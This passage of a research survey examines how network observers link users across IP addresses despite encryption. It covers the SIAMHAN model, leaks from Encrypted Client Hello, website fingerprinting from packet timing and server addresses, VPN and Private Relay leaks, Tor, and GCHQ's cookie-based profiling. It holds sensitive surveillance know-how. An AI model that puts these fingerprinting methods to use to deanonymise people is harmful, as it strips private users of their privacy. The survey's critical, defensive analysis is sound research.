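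Yu and colleagues also found that altering a field only in the test data can be misleading. YaTC's macro F1 score on the malware dataset fell from 0.994 to 0.884 when they replaced the internet addresses with zeros in the test data. It returned to 0.995 when they also did so in the training data, so the model didn't need the addresses to reach that score. For ET-BERT on the 120 websites, the score fell from 0.824 to 0.043 and recovered only to 0.353. Cui and colleagues don't say whether they retrained SIAMHAN for their experiment with random client addresses, so part of the drop may come from the model not having been trained on such addresses.

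### Labels and datasets that undermine the test

Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Enigma of Encrypted Network Traffic Classifiers*, found that much of the traffic in the standard datasets was not encrypted, which is a more basic problem. In four widely used datasets, 98.9%, 94.7%, 89.3% and 69.7% of sessions were unencrypted. The two highest figures are for the VPN and malware datasets that Yu and colleagues used, so the large drops in their tests on those datasets may be weak evidence about TLS. SIAMHAN doesn't have this problem, because its inputs came from TLS connections.

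Wickramasinghe and colleagues also ran 348 experiments in which they hid parts of the traffic from leading classifiers. One of their concerns was that researchers often use the server name to label a connection and then leave it in the model's input, so the input contains the answer. In the backbone data used by Sharma and colleagues, for example, the labels came from server names, and a simple decision tree that received only the server name scored 0.967, far better than any of the models that classified the traffic itself.

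SIAMHAN's input did not include the cookies that supplied its labels, so the model could not get the labels directly from them. Information about the labels may still have leaked indirectly, through the additional servers that people contact when they visit the site that set the cookie.

The retests are consistent with models learning some real information. Liu and colleagues hid addresses and ports, kept connections separate, and still recognised the 120 websites with 90.35% accuracy using a new model. Accuracy fell to 61.14% when they scrambled the contents of the first packet, which often contained the server's unencrypted handshake message, but only to 89.04% when they scrambled the other four packets. The model evidently learned from the readable part of the handshake. This makes it more plausible that SIAMHAN also found real information there, although the dataset had no ClientHello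 messages and so provides no evidence about client settings.

### Moving a model to another network

*One Task to Rule Them All* (Akbari, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested three published models on one another's datasets. The models performed similarly on most of the data, but each did unusually well on the dataset from its own paper. SIAMHAN's accuracy figures also come from the dataset its designers collected for it.

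Akbari and colleagues trained models to recognise online services on one real network and tested them on another, with server names hidden. Even with plenty of labelled training data, the best models scored only 30% to 40%. A very simple method, which gives each connection the label of the most similar connection in the training data, scored nearly as well.

Sharma and colleagues trained their model on either the 5G recordings or the backbone traffic and tested it on the other. With only three types of service to choose from, it scored 0.246 in one direction and 0.286 in the other, no better than a trivial guess. Adding five labelled connections of each type from the new network raised the scores to 0.676 and 0.416 respectively. The researchers ran this experiment only once, and the two datasets differ in much more than the network.

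SIAMHAN might lose less accuracy outside its dataset than these classifiers, because it compares two addresses on the same network and doesn't have to recognise a fixed list of services. If it did need retraining for a new network, the observer would already have to know some users' addresses on that network. Cui and colleagues identified such users through unencrypted websites, which have become rarer. By October 2024, according to Google figures quoted by Wickramasinghe and colleagues, more than 93% of pages loaded in Chrome used encryption.

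## What remains visible once server names are encrypted

Many methods for recognising users rely on server names, which Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) hides from network observers. ECH became a standard only on 4 March 2026, when the RFC Editor published *RFC 9849 on TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (2026). Observers can still see client addresses, server addresses and packet timing, so ECH's effect on address linking depends on how many sites use it and how much observers can infer from what remains visible.

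### How ECH hides a name

Suppose Anna opens www.example.org, a site whose traffic passes through Cloudflare.

1. Her browser looks up the site in the DNS. Along with an address, it receives a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to Cloudflare, and a public name, cloudflare-ech.com, which many sites share.
2. The browser writes the real ClientHello, called the inner one. This contains www.example.org and other revealing settings, such as the application protocols the browser wants to use. The browser encrypts it with the public key.
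3. The browser puts the encrypted message inside an outer ClientHello, which gives cloudflare-ech.com as the server name, and sends it.
4. Cloudflare's server decrypts the inner message and continues the handshake for www.example.org. It sends the certificate encrypted, as always in TLS 1.3.

An observer learns that Anna contacted one of the sites behind cloudflare-ech.com, but not which one. Stritzke, Betzer and Dietze (2025) checked this on a small test network, where their recordings showed only the outer name with ECH on and the real name with it off.

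The public name also helps the browser recover from errors. If Anna's browser has an outdated key, the server can't read the inner message, which names the site she wants. The server then completes the handshake as cloudflare-ech.com and supplies a new key, and the browser tries again. An earlier design encrypted only the server name and had no such procedure, so an outdated key broke the connection.

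Browsers that support ECH also add a dummy version of the encrypted field, filled with random data, to their other connections. A network that blocked every ClientHello containing the field would block a lot of ordinary traffic. The outer message has to offer ciphers and other settings, so an observer can still take a TLS fingerprint of the browser.

ECH achieves very little without encrypted DNS. If the browser sends its DNS lookup in plain text, the observer can read www.example.org there before the browser hides it in the handshake. Someone able to alter traffic could also remove the key from the DNS answer, and the browser would then send an ordinary ClientHello. Digital signatures on DNS records would expose this, but Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello*, found them on only 15 of 1.1 million records with ECH keys.

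Cloudflare is Firefox's default encrypted DNS provider, so it may see the server name in Anna's lookup and again when it decrypts her ClientHello.

### How many sites and browsers use it

Hajda and colleagues repeatedly looked up the DNS records of 13,428,012 domains between August 2024 and February 2025. Of these, 1,106,666 (8.2%) had ECH on 19 February 2025. Cloudflare was responsible for 99.99% of the domains with ECH. It had turned ECH on by default for its free-plan customers in August and September 2024.

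Because of this concentration, over a million domains could share the same public name, so it reveals little about which one a user is visiting. Groups outside Cloudflare were much smaller. Some sites used their own name as the public one, which left it visible.

The researchers also analysed Firefox usage data from April to September 2025. On a typical day, 21.46% of Firefox clients used ECH at least once. But only about 180 million handshakes a day used it, while more than 60 billion contained the dummy field, so about 0.3% of these handshakes had real protection. The researchers call their estimate of daily users a conservative lower bound, but they calculated the 21.46% by dividing a minimum for ECH users by a minimum for all users, so the true share could be higher or lower.

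In *Encrypted Client Hello Is Coming*, Merlach, Trevisan and Giordano (2025) found a similar gap in a month of traffic from a working network. The ECH field appeared in 59% of QUIC connections, but only a negligible share went to servers that supported it.

ECH use among popular sites showed little sign of growth in early 2025. Niere, Lange and colleagues, in *Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) in Censorship Circumvention* (2025), tested servers from a list of the million most popular sites. According to a summary by Lantern, which makes anti-censorship software, the number of sites that published ECH keys fell from about 180,000 in November 2024 to about 150,000 in April 2025. Only six servers outside Cloudflare completed an ECH handshake. Hajda and colleagues counted 154,981 sites with keys on a version of the same list in July 2025.

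Server software has since added support for ECH. *Encrypted Client Hello* (Ullrich, 2026) notes that the standard came out with a companion describing how to deliver the keys through DNS. In *ECH Is Done, But Can We Make It Work?*, Ristić reported in April 2026 that OpenSSL, the encryption library on most servers, had added ECH in version 4.0, and that the web server Nginx supported it in version 1.30.0. He expected the new OpenSSL to take years to reach operating systems, and still named Cloudflare as the only server-side provider.

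Ristić describes browser support for ECH as very good, but Hajda and colleagues list Safari's support as experimental and off by default in February 2026. Most iPhone users probably had no protection from ECH at that time.

Some governments also block ECH. Niere and colleagues report that Russian filtering devices have begun to censor ECH connections to Cloudflare. The devices can recognise these connections by the public name, which hides the individual site but reveals that ECH is in use. Hajda and colleagues write that China and Iran appear to interfere with encrypted DNS instead, which can stop browsers from obtaining the keys ECH needs.

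Ristić would prefer browsers to pick the outer name at random from all the sites a provider hosts. This would be difficult because the browser must also be able to trust a replacement key from a server that can't read its message.

### Names that leak during a visit

Anna's browser may hide the name of the site she opens and then reveal it while loading the page. To see how often this happens, Hajda and colleagues used automated Firefox in July 2025 to open 150,778 sites that offered ECH. They counted a site as exposed if any request within a given range lacked ECH, encrypted DNS or both.

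| Requests checked | Share of sites exposed |
|---|---|
| First request | 2.72% |
| All requests to the site's own domain | 8.90% |
| Also requests to domains that redirected the browser | 14.75% |
| Every request on the page | 99.74% |

In 5,207 cases, the main domain used ECH but one or more of its subdomains never did. The subdomain was most often "www" (1,677 cases), followed by "cdn", a common label for servers that deliver images and scripts. If the page at example.org loads a picture from cdn.example.org without ECH, the observer learns the site's name. The site's owner can't always fix this, because another company may run the subdomain's server.

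The 99.74% figure mostly reflects fonts, advertisements, trackers and other material from outside companies, whose names don't directly reveal the site visited. It therefore overstates the risk for someone who only wants to hide which site they visited.

Those names matter more for recognising a returning user. Vassio and colleagues recognised most campus users from background domains alone. ECH would hide some of those domains too, so the result doesn't apply directly. No known study has tested how well an observer could recognise people from the names that remain. Hajda and colleagues also leave open whether these names are enough to identify the hidden site.

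The audit covered only first visits to start pages with one browser configuration. A longer session would probably expose more names. But the browser was set to use ordinary DNS whenever encrypted DNS failed, and a stricter setting would have prevented some of the leaks.

### Recovering names from packet sizes and timing

A hidden server name may also be recoverable from how a connection behaves. Trevisan, Soro and colleagues (2023) tested this on university campus traffic in *Attacking DoH and ECH*. In July 2019 they recorded 340 million TLS connections from 3,995 client addresses. The server names were still readable, so the researchers could hide them from a model and check its predictions.

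Their main experiment used one day's traffic to the networks of 35 organisations, including Google, Amazon and Cloudflare. They selected 708 host names with at least 1,000 connections each, together accounting for 82% of this traffic, and labelled the rest "others". The model learned from half the clients' connections and predicted the host names for the other half. A server's address usually shows which company runs it, so the model only had to choose among that company's names. The model used about 200 measurements of each connection, such as the sizes of the first packets and the gaps between them.

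The model's F1 score was above 0.8 for about 80% of the names, with a median of 0.94. In a simulation, padding every packet to the maximum size reduced the median to 0.75, and the model relied more on timing. The padding increased traffic volume by about 17%.

The researchers also used the guesses to rebuild each user's list of sites. This result is the most relevant to address linking because such a list is a destination profile. They tested 594 users who had contacted more than 100 domains that day. For about 80% of them, the rebuilt list contained over 90% of the correct names. For 86% of users, fewer than 10% of the names on the list were wrong.

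But the rebuilt lists leave out unpopular sites, which are often the most useful for telling people apart. When the researchers lowered the minimum number of connections, only 23% of the names with 50 to 100 training examples scored above 0.75. Leaving out unpopular sites might not protect people much, since Herrmann and colleagues linked students almost as accurately using only the 1,000 most popular host names.

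The experiment is weaker evidence about ECH as people use it now. Cloudflare runs nearly all the sites with ECH, but only nine of the 708 names belonged to its network. Those nine received 25% of the sample's traffic to Cloudflare. The model's task did not include naming the rest, and choosing among nine names is much easier than choosing among a million.

The test connections didn't use ECH either. Real ECH changes the size of the ClientHello, and the sizes of early messages were among the model's most useful inputs. A model trained on connections without ECH might therefore do worse on connections that use it.

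An observer would also need good training data from the same network. The median F1 score was 0.11 with examples from 40 clients and 0.66 with examples from 200. Training on more than 36,000 automated visits to six popular sites, instead of on real users' traffic, gave much poorer results. For three of the sites, the model found fewer than a tenth of the connections. Automated browsers apparently didn't reproduce the variety of real devices, connections and habits.

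This dependence on real users could make the attack harder as ECH spreads, because the observer trains the model on traffic from users whose server names are still readable. But the observer doesn't constantly need new examples, since a model trained on the first day still had a median score of 0.90 four weeks later.

### Recognising sites by their servers' addresses

An observer may not need packet sizes to identify a website if the server addresses are distinctive enough. In *Domain Name Encryption Is Not Enough*, Hoang, Akhavan Niaki and colleagues (2021) tried to identify websites from these addresses alone. They visited 208,191 sites repeatedly from an American academic network between March and May 2020. About half were among the most popular sites on the web, and about half dealt with subjects such as religion, sexuality, medicine and gambling, with a few thousand sites in both groups.

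The simplest method uses only the IP address of the first server the browser contacts. It identified the 52% of sites that did not share an IP address with another site.

For the rest, the researchers used the other servers that supply parts of a page. They recorded which domains each site loaded, then repeatedly looked up those domains' addresses. To identify a visit, they compared its sequence of addresses with the list for every site that could have used the first address. They weighted domains by rarity with the same formula as TF-IDF, using base-2 logarithms. Google Analytics appeared on 55% of the sites, so its main domain had a weight of only 0.87, while a domain that appeared on a single site had a weight of 17.7. When several domains shared an address, the address received their average weight. The researchers chose the site with the highest total as their guess.

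A refined version also considered roughly when the browser contacted each server, because some parts of a page have to load before others.

| Sites | Number | First address only | All addresses | All addresses and rough order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 208,191 | 52% | 84% | 91% |
| Popular | 93,661 | 63% | 92% | 96% |
| Sensitive | 120,293 | 43% | 78% | 87% |
| Both popular and sensitive | 5,763 | 53% | 95% | 99% |

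The overall figures are too high for most sites with ECH, because a site with its own address gains little from ECH. Assuming the methods identified every site with its own address, they identified about 67% of the sites with shared addresses, or 81% with the rough order. These figures are still high, but they are a better guide to sites behind a company such as Cloudflare.

The first address is also less useful when measured by traffic rather than by sites. Trevisan and colleagues found that only 24% of traffic in the campus data came from server addresses with a single domain, because popular services tend to use large shared networks.

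The simpler method still identified 80% of sites when Hoang and colleagues simulated a return visit after five minutes, with much of the page already stored in the browser. It also identified 80% when they used the Brave browser, which blocks advertisements and trackers. The refined method identified about 70% with address lists that were two months old.

The test favoured the observer in other ways. Every site visited was on the observer's list, whereas more than 362 million domains were registered at the time. The researchers opened only start pages, one site at a time. They also assumed that the observer had already separated the traffic of people behind a shared address, which is part of the problem address linking is supposed to solve.

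An observer may be able to link users without identifying the sites they visit. If Anna's computer contacts the same unusual server on Monday and Tuesday, that is evidence of a link even if the observer doesn't know what the server does. SIAMHAN still classified 91% of address pairs correctly without server names. ECH should make more difference for sites behind Cloudflare, where two people who visit different sites may contact the same address.

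### Recognising users without server names or addresses

Neither experiment tried to match a person's traffic across two client addresses. Two newer studies look for signs of the user in the traffic itself, without using server names or even server addresses.

*Smartphone User Fingerprinting on Wireless Traffic* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduces U-Print, a system that captures Wi-Fi signals from outside a room. Wi-Fi encryption hides the internet addresses, so U-Print can observe only the size, direction and time of each transmission and the phone's hardware address, which may be random and change periodically.

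U-Print predicts which app someone is using and what they are doing in it, such as sending a text message or making a voice call. It collects these predictions into sequences of 20 steps, then groups similar sequences, with one group for each user. It estimates the number of users from the data.

The researchers tested U-Print on 12 volunteers who used their phones freely in three university offices for a week. Removing irrelevant traffic left 25 hours of recordings. U-Print assigned 98.4% of sequences to the right person.

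This is less impressive than it sounds, because the offices had three, four and five people, so random guessing would be right 20% to 33% of the time. Accuracy was lowest in the largest group, at 97.4%, and the experiment was too small to show how quickly accuracy would fall among hundreds of people.

When comparing sequences, U-Print also used hardware addresses and treated any two sequences from the same address as identical, whatever the user had done. The researchers don't give separate results for phones whose address had changed. Neighbouring sequences may also share 19 of their 20 steps, and the researchers don't explain how they kept such near-duplicates from appearing in both the training and test data.

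U-Print is meant to follow people whose phones change address, which is close to address linking. But the listener has to be near the room, and the experiment didn't include tracking anyone from one network to another. The results show that app habits can distinguish a few colleagues, which is useful to an observer who already knows who is in the office.

In *PersonaFingerprint*, Song, Wang and Martin (2026) used far more data but recruited no users. They wrote 15 personas, such as a price-sensitive shopper, a cautious older person and an impatient skimmer. A large language model played each persona, using screenshots to decide what to do next, and a second AI agent carried out its instructions in a real browser. The agents visited ten websites, including Amazon, YouTube and Reddit.

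The researchers divided the traffic into about 800,000 windows of 1,000 packets. Their classifier used only packet sizes, directions and timing to label each window with a persona or "other". It was right about 84% of the time on traffic from all ten sites, although the same part of the paper also reports about 80% for what seems to be the same task. The researchers put each browsing session entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data, so the classifier couldn't succeed by matching neighbouring windows from one session.

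Accuracy rose from 55% with 500 training windows per persona to 84% with 5,000. Song and colleagues worry that AI agents could make such data cheap for an attacker to produce. Automated visits failed in the experiment by Trevisan and colleagues, which is a reason for caution, although their browsers followed a fixed list of pages and didn't try to behave like different people.

The agents also played additional personas, whose traffic the classifier had learned to label "other". In tests on single websites, it still wrongly assigned an average of 34.4% of their windows to one of the 15 main types. An observer who used the classifier on the public would presumably make many such errors, since few people closely match a character described in one paragraph.

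PersonaFingerprint is further from linking addresses than U-Print is. Its classifier recognises a type of behaviour that thousands of people might share, although Song and colleagues write that traffic can reveal "who is browsing". Each agent also had instructions to stay in character, whereas a real person may skim the news in the morning and compare prices carefully at night. At most, the persona could be one more weak clue when an observer compares two addresses. The researchers leave tests with real users, and tests over days or weeks, to future work.

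### The dispute over hiding names

Schools, companies and network operators also read server names, sometimes because the law requires them to filter or record traffic. *Encrypted Client Hello Deployment Considerations* (Campling, Vixie and colleagues, July 2026) sets out their case. It is an independent draft with no official standing as a standard. Several contributors work for Broadcom, which sells network security products.

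Their strongest example is a school where pupils use their own phones and laptops. The school can't easily install software on these devices, so its network filter blocks unsuitable sites by reading server names, without decrypting the pages. Some schools must filter sites to meet legal duties or qualify for funding. If ECH hides the names, the school may have to demand more control over pupils' devices or keep them off the network.

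Companies use server names to detect computers that contact known malicious sites, and Campling and colleagues warn that attackers could use ECH to hide these connections. Small firms may be unable to afford other tools. Internet providers that have to block illegal sites may block server addresses instead of names, which also cuts off innocent sites at the same address. Ristić describes a similar problem in Spain, where large parts of Cloudflare's network stop working during football matches.

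Campling and colleagues also object that a browser may turn on ECH without the device owner's knowledge, whereas people usually choose to install a VPN. They argue that ECH could even reduce privacy, because an organisation that can no longer identify suspicious connections by server name may decide to decrypt far more traffic. They accept that ECH has benefits and say they don't question the standard itself.

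Ristić, who supports ECH, accepts that companies may have legitimate reasons to monitor their networks. They can still do so by controlling DNS on their networks and removing the ECH keys from the answers, or by installing a certificate on their computers that lets them decrypt the traffic. Ristić also counts governments that censor the internet among the enemies of privacy. He writes that censorship is routine even in countries that people think of as democratic, and he sees Russia's reaction to ECH as proof that ECH is needed.

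Campling and colleagues list similar measures and add that managers can turn ECH off in some browsers. These measures work reasonably well on an organisation's own computers, but are much less reliable on a visitor's phone or in an app with built-in ECH and no setting to disable it.

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about devices that the network's operator doesn't manage. Unless such a device cooperates, ECH can't show the server name to a school's filter while hiding it from a stranger monitoring a café's Wi-Fi, because both see the same traffic.

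## Experiments with countermeasures

Encrypting server names removes only part of the evidence a model can use to link addresses, so Cui and colleagues tested ways to disguise the rest from SIAMHAN. They also proposed, but did not test, keeping the traffic away from the observer.

### Four disguises for the traffic

The researchers applied four disguises to their recorded data, first separately and then together. The table shows SIAMHAN's accuracy.

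| Disguise | Linking | Tracking | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2% | 99.0% | 88.0% |
| Random client addresses | 85.5% | 90.5% | 80.8% |
| Random browser settings | 87.8% | 89.7% | 81.0% |
| Background traffic from other browsers | 87.1% | 92.2% | 82.3% |
| Background traffic to other online services | 89.3% | 91.0% | 83.0% |
| All four | 70.5% | 76.9% | 64.3% |

Cui and colleagues explain that each countermeasure had little effect on its own because the model uses several kinds of similarity. Even if Anna's laptop has a random address on Tuesday, its cipher list and the library server it contacts can still match Monday's. Background traffic adds servers to her graph but does not remove the ones she uses.

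Using all four disguises together reduced linking accuracy by 22.7 percentage points, close to the 23.1-point sum of their separate reductions. If the model could fully replace one kind of evidence with another, the combined reduction should have been much larger than that sum. Each disguise apparently removed some evidence that the model couldn't get elsewhere, so a user would need all four for the full effect.

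Even then, SIAMHAN's discovery accuracy was higher than any of the four simpler methods achieved on undisguised traffic. The paper gives only accuracy for these tests, so we don't know whether the model missed more real links, which would protect Anna, or made more false ones, which would add a stranger's browsing to her record.

The paper also doesn't report any test of the model after training on disguised traffic. Yu and colleagues saw some traffic classifiers recover partly or fully after retraining on altered data. The figures for SIAMHAN may therefore show how well the disguises work against an observer who isn't expecting them.

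### What the disguises would cost

A real device can't randomise its whole address, because replies have to reach its network. It can change only the last part, as devices already do with temporary addresses. If the experiment randomised the first part too, it hid more than a device could hide by itself.

Random browser settings could break connections. If a browser offers a cipher it can't use and the server chooses it, the handshake fails. An odd combination of settings could also make the user look like a bot to websites that check TLS fingerprints.

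The researchers added background traffic equal in volume to each user's own. This would double a user's total, or triple it if each of the two kinds of background traffic matched the user's own. Someone who uses 20 GB of mobile data a month would need 40 or 60 GB. The actual increase could be much smaller, because the researchers don't specify whether "volume" means the amount of data or the number of connections, and SIAMHAN doesn't use packet sizes.

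Software would also have to choose believable destinations. If it contacted the same ones every day, they would become another habit that could be used to recognise the user. Some choices could also cause trouble. If the software contacted a gambling site, for example, the network's log would record the connection as if Anna had made it herself.

### Moving the traffic out of sight

VPNs, relays and Tor send traffic through servers run by other companies or volunteers, so the internet provider no longer sees its final destination. Address sharing instead hides a user among other customers. The table shows who can see what in each case.

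| Protection | What the internet provider still sees | Who else sees the destinations | Address that websites see |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPN | User's address, VPN server, packet sizes and timing | VPN company, which also sees the user's address | VPN server's |
| Two-hop relay | User's address, first relay, packet sizes and timing | Second relay, which doesn't see the user's address | Second relay's |
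| Tor | User's address, entry relay, packet sizes and timing | Exit relay, which doesn't see the user's address | Exit relay's |
| Address shared by a provider's customers | Everything it saw before | Nobody new | One shared by many customers |

### VPNs that overlook IPv6

A virtual private network (VPN) encrypts a device's traffic and sends it to the VPN company's server, which forwards it under its own address. Anna's internet provider would see a connection to one server instead of her destination profile. The encrypted connection would also hide the ClientHellos for the sites she visits.

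Cui and colleagues write that a VPN could make their attack impracticable. This is true for an observer between Anna and the VPN server, but the VPN company can see everything her provider used to see. An observer between the VPN server and the websites can still read the ClientHellos, although they usually come from an address she shares with other customers.

Some VPNs carry only IPv4 traffic. If such a VPN doesn't turn off IPv6 on the device, the browser may contact some sites directly over IPv6. The user's internet provider then sees those connections, and a site that receives traffic over both protocols can link the VPN's address to the user's own.

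In *Smoothing Rough Edges of IPv6 in VPNs*, Cho and Heidemann (2025) measured how often this happens. They analysed 30 days of visits to WhatIsMyIPAddress.com in February and March 2025. The site loads parts of its page over IPv4 and parts over IPv6, so it records both addresses if the visitor has both. They counted a leak when the IPv4 address belonged to a VPN and the IPv6 address to an ordinary internet provider.

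The average IPv4-only VPN leaked in 6.5% of all sessions, compared with 2.9% for VPNs that support IPv6. But many visitors had no IPv6 address to leak. Among those who had one, leak rates for IPv4-only services ranged from about 5% to 95%. The paper's abstract gives a range of 5% to 57%, which doesn't match either calculation.

Earlier researchers who installed VPNs on test devices found such leaks in all 14 services tested in 2015, but in only 5 of 80 in 2022. Cho and Heidemann found that 12 services previously considered safe still leaked for at least 5% of their users. They suggest that users' own settings or faults in operating systems may cause some of these leaks, which a test on a clean device would miss.

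The sample may not be typical, because people often visit the site to solve network problems. It may also miss many VPN users. One VPN company told the researchers that their database contained only about 1% of the company's server addresses.

A VPN can also fail briefly while it is switched on. PrivacySavvy's *iOS VPN Flaw Exposes Users Real IP Addresses During App Updates* describes a test in which an iPhone running iOS 26.4.2 revealed its real IP address while its VPN app was updating.

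### Apple's two-hop relay

A VPN company can see who its customers are and which sites they visit. A two-hop relay splits this information between two operators. Apple's version, iCloud Private Relay, is part of the paid iCloud+ subscription. Apple introduced it in June 2021, according to *Investigating Traffic Analysis Attacks on Apple iCloud Private Relay* by Zohaib, Sheffey and Houmansadr.

Apple runs the first relay and can see the user's address but not the website's. Akamai, Cloudflare or Fastly runs the second and can see the website but not the user's address. *Recent Trends on Privacy-Preserving Technologies under Standardization at the IETF* (2023) notes that the first relay's address identifies relay traffic, so the internet provider can tell that someone is using the service.

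Private Relay still covered only Safari in November 2026, according to *How does iCloud Private Relay's security compare to VPN alternatives?* (Espósito, 2026). This gap matters for address linking because some of the background domains that identified campus users came from programs other than the browser. An internet provider could still observe such traffic from an iPhone or Mac with the relay on.

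The division between the two operators may also be incomplete. *An investigation into Apple's new Relay network* (Sattler, 2023) describes a test in which a laptop's first and second relays were both in Akamai's network, behind the same router. Whoever runs that network could observe traffic entering and leaving the service and try to match the two, as in attacks on Tor. Sattler concludes that this breaks Apple's promise at the network level. The test did not show that anyone had matched traffic this way.

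In August 2026, researchers found that some of Safari's traffic did not go through the relays. Haj Bakry (2026), in *IP and DNS Leaks in WebKit Affecting Proxy Browsers*, traced the problem to three features of WebKit, Apple's browser engine: advance lookup of domain names, support for passkeys and a newer type of connection. The last two could reveal the user's real IP address to a website. According to Constantin (2026), in *Apple Private Relay leaks the IP addresses it hides*, opening a page was enough to trigger the passkey leak, and the news site 404 Media confirmed that a test site could read a protected user's IP address.

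Haj Bakry and his co-author, Tommy Mysk, sell a competing private browser, but it had the same fault. CyberInsider reports that Apple later fixed the leaks in Safari without mentioning the fix in its security notes. Other browsers that use WebKit's proxy settings remained exposed unless their developers blocked the three features.

The relay can also slow browsing. *Measuring the Performance of iCloud Private Relay* found slower downloads in some tests, although traffic through the relay was sometimes faster than a direct connection. Few people seem to have used the service at first. DENOG's talk *Private relay services*, given at a network operators' conference in November 2023, put the relay's share of total traffic at tenths of a percent.

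### Browser services from Google and Mozilla

Google planned a narrower service for Chrome, called IP Protection. *Intent to Ship* (Rizvi, 2025) proposed using it only in Incognito mode, and only for listed domains that supply content to other companies' pages. Many of these domains belonged to advertising and tracking companies. CyberInsider reported that traffic to the listed domains would pass through two proxies.

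This would have made it harder for those companies to recognise someone across sites by IP address. It would have done little against an internet provider, because the browser would still have contacted the main site directly.

Google retired IP Protection in October 2025, along with several other privacy technologies. *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* (Chavez, 2025) cites low adoption and feedback about the technologies' expected value. It gives these reasons for the whole group, so it doesn't show how many people had used IP Protection.

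By contrast, Mozilla added a free VPN to Firefox in March 2026. The VPN offers 50 GB a month and was initially available on desktop computers in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and France, according to Mozilla's *A free VPN you can trust, now built into Firefox*. Techlore reported in August 2026 that the VPN had reached Android.

Firefox's built-in VPN protects only the browser's own traffic. When users reach the monthly limit, the browser asks for confirmation before continuing without protection. Mozilla's announcement doesn't mention dividing the service between two operators, as Apple does. According to Tom's Guide's *Firefox launches its built-in VPN*, Mozilla learns from its proxy provider how much data people use but not which sites they visit, and users' IP addresses stay in server logs for up to 90 days.

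### Tor

Volunteers run Tor's relays, and no single relay sees both the user's address and the destination. If Anna used Tor, her internet provider could no longer profile her destinations, and websites would see the address of an exit relay that many people share.

Her provider could still tell that she uses Tor, and so could any other network on the way to the entry relay. *An Extended View on Measuring Tor AS-level Adversaries* (2024) estimated how likely particular networks were to carry this traffic for users in Germany, the United States and Russia. For IPv4, the same networks had the highest probabilities in 2020 and 2022. According to the study, a position on this part of the route may be enough to identify Tor users, but not to match their traffic with its destination. To match them, an observer also needs to see traffic beyond the exit relay, as in the DeepCorr experiments.

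The leaks found in August 2026 affected Tor browsers on iPhones, because these have to use WebKit, but not the official Tor Browser on desktop computers.

### Shared addresses

Cui and colleagues consider address sharing a promising defence. It is already common on IPv4, where providers use it to save addresses rather than protect privacy. Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, measured this sharing using logs from a large content delivery company.

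Their method needs only the number of requests per hour. One household's requests are irregular, but those of many households together rise and fall smoothly each day. They tested this by adding up traffic from addresses that each served one household, and concluded that an address with a smooth daily pattern generally has at least 50 to 100 subscribers behind it.

In July 2025, shared addresses accounted for 41.1% of IPv4 traffic but only 5.6% of IPv6 traffic. Sharing is therefore rare on IPv6, the protocol that SIAMHAN targets. On IPv4, the proportion of traffic from shared addresses grew from 36% in January 2024 to 45% in October 2025.

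Even 5.6% probably overstates how many IPv6 users have this protection, because the researchers counted IPv6 prefixes rather than full addresses. Anna's residence could count as shared because all the rooms have the same prefix, even though each laptop has its own address. Much of the shared IPv6 traffic came from one large American provider, which appears to give several mobile customers the same prefix.

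About half of the shared IPv4 traffic came from networks where customers also had IPv6 addresses that were not shared by as many people. On those networks, someone could be one of hundreds behind an IPv4 address and still be easy to single out when a site uses IPv6.

Address sharing doesn't hide anything from the provider that arranges it. A website that blocks one abusive user's address may also block hundreds of innocent customers who share it.

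### What individuals can do, and what they can't

Anna can choose a VPN that covers her whole device and supports IPv6, then check which addresses websites see while it is on. She can use Tor Browser on her laptop for visits she especially wants to keep separate. She should also install updates, since the fix for Private Relay came in a regular update. She has to decide which company to trust, because her VPN provider could build the same profile of her that her internet provider could.

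An individual user can't do much about her TLS settings, because making them unusual would make her easier to recognise. Browser makers can give millions of people the same settings and check that new features don't bypass a proxy. On iPhones, much of this depends on Apple, because its rules require other browsers to use WebKit. VPN companies can prevent many leaks by supporting IPv6 fully, as Cho and Heidemann recommend.

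Network operators decide whether customers share addresses and whether relays work on their networks. *Towards a Tectonic Traffic Shift?* (2022) found that some of its measurement points used a DNS resolver that blocked Private Relay. Operators also worry that widespread relay use would make capacity and outages harder to manage.

Standards bodies can reduce the problems caused by shared prefixes. Hsu and colleagues mention a document published in May 2026 that proposes a way for operators to report them, which could help websites avoid blocking whole groups of customers. It is unclear how many operators will use it.

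Standards also affect how much VPN users benefit from IPv6 support. Cho and Heidemann found that 54% of visitors whose VPN carried both IPv4 and IPv6 used IPv4, compared with 13% of people without a VPN. Five of the six VPN apps they tested gave the device a private IPv6 address, which operating systems rank below IPv4. This doesn't expose the user, but it gives VPN companies less reason to add IPv6. The researchers propose a new range of VPN addresses that operating systems would rank higher. They made it work on Linux, but other operating systems would have to adopt the new ranking too.

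## Evidence of use by governments and the law on traffic data

Two large leaks show how governments have linked web traffic to people. One concerns GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, between about 2007 and 2012. The other comes from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells filtering and surveillance equipment to governments, and covers events up to 2024. The systems in both leaks usually linked traffic to a person through an exact identifier, such as a login cookie or a SIM card, rather than through a model that compared people's habits.

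### GCHQ's profiles of web users

*Profiled* (Gallagher, 2015) describes more than two dozen secret documents that Edward Snowden gave to The Intercept. They show that GCHQ planned a system called KARMA POLICE in 2007 and 2008. Its aim, quoted in Techdirt's *GCHQ's Karma Police* (2015), was to correlate "every user visible to passive SIGINT" (signals intelligence) with every website they visited. The phrase covers anyone whose traffic the agency could record passively.

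The traffic came from probes on international fibre-optic cables and went into a store named Black Hole, which took in more than 1.1 trillion records between August 2007 and March 2009. By the end of that period, 41% of its contents concerned web browsing. Analysts used KARMA POLICE to see which IP addresses had visited a site, and another system, MUTANT BROTH, to find the person behind an IP address by searching intercepted cookies. A cookie could contain a username or an email address, so analysts could go from an IP address to an account, or from an account to the IP addresses it had used. MUTANT BROTH gave them access to more than 18 billion cookies and similar records from one six-month period.

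Cookies like these link two addresses without any statistical analysis. The SIAMHAN study later used unencrypted cookies, the same kind of evidence GCHQ relied on, to label users in its ground-truth data.

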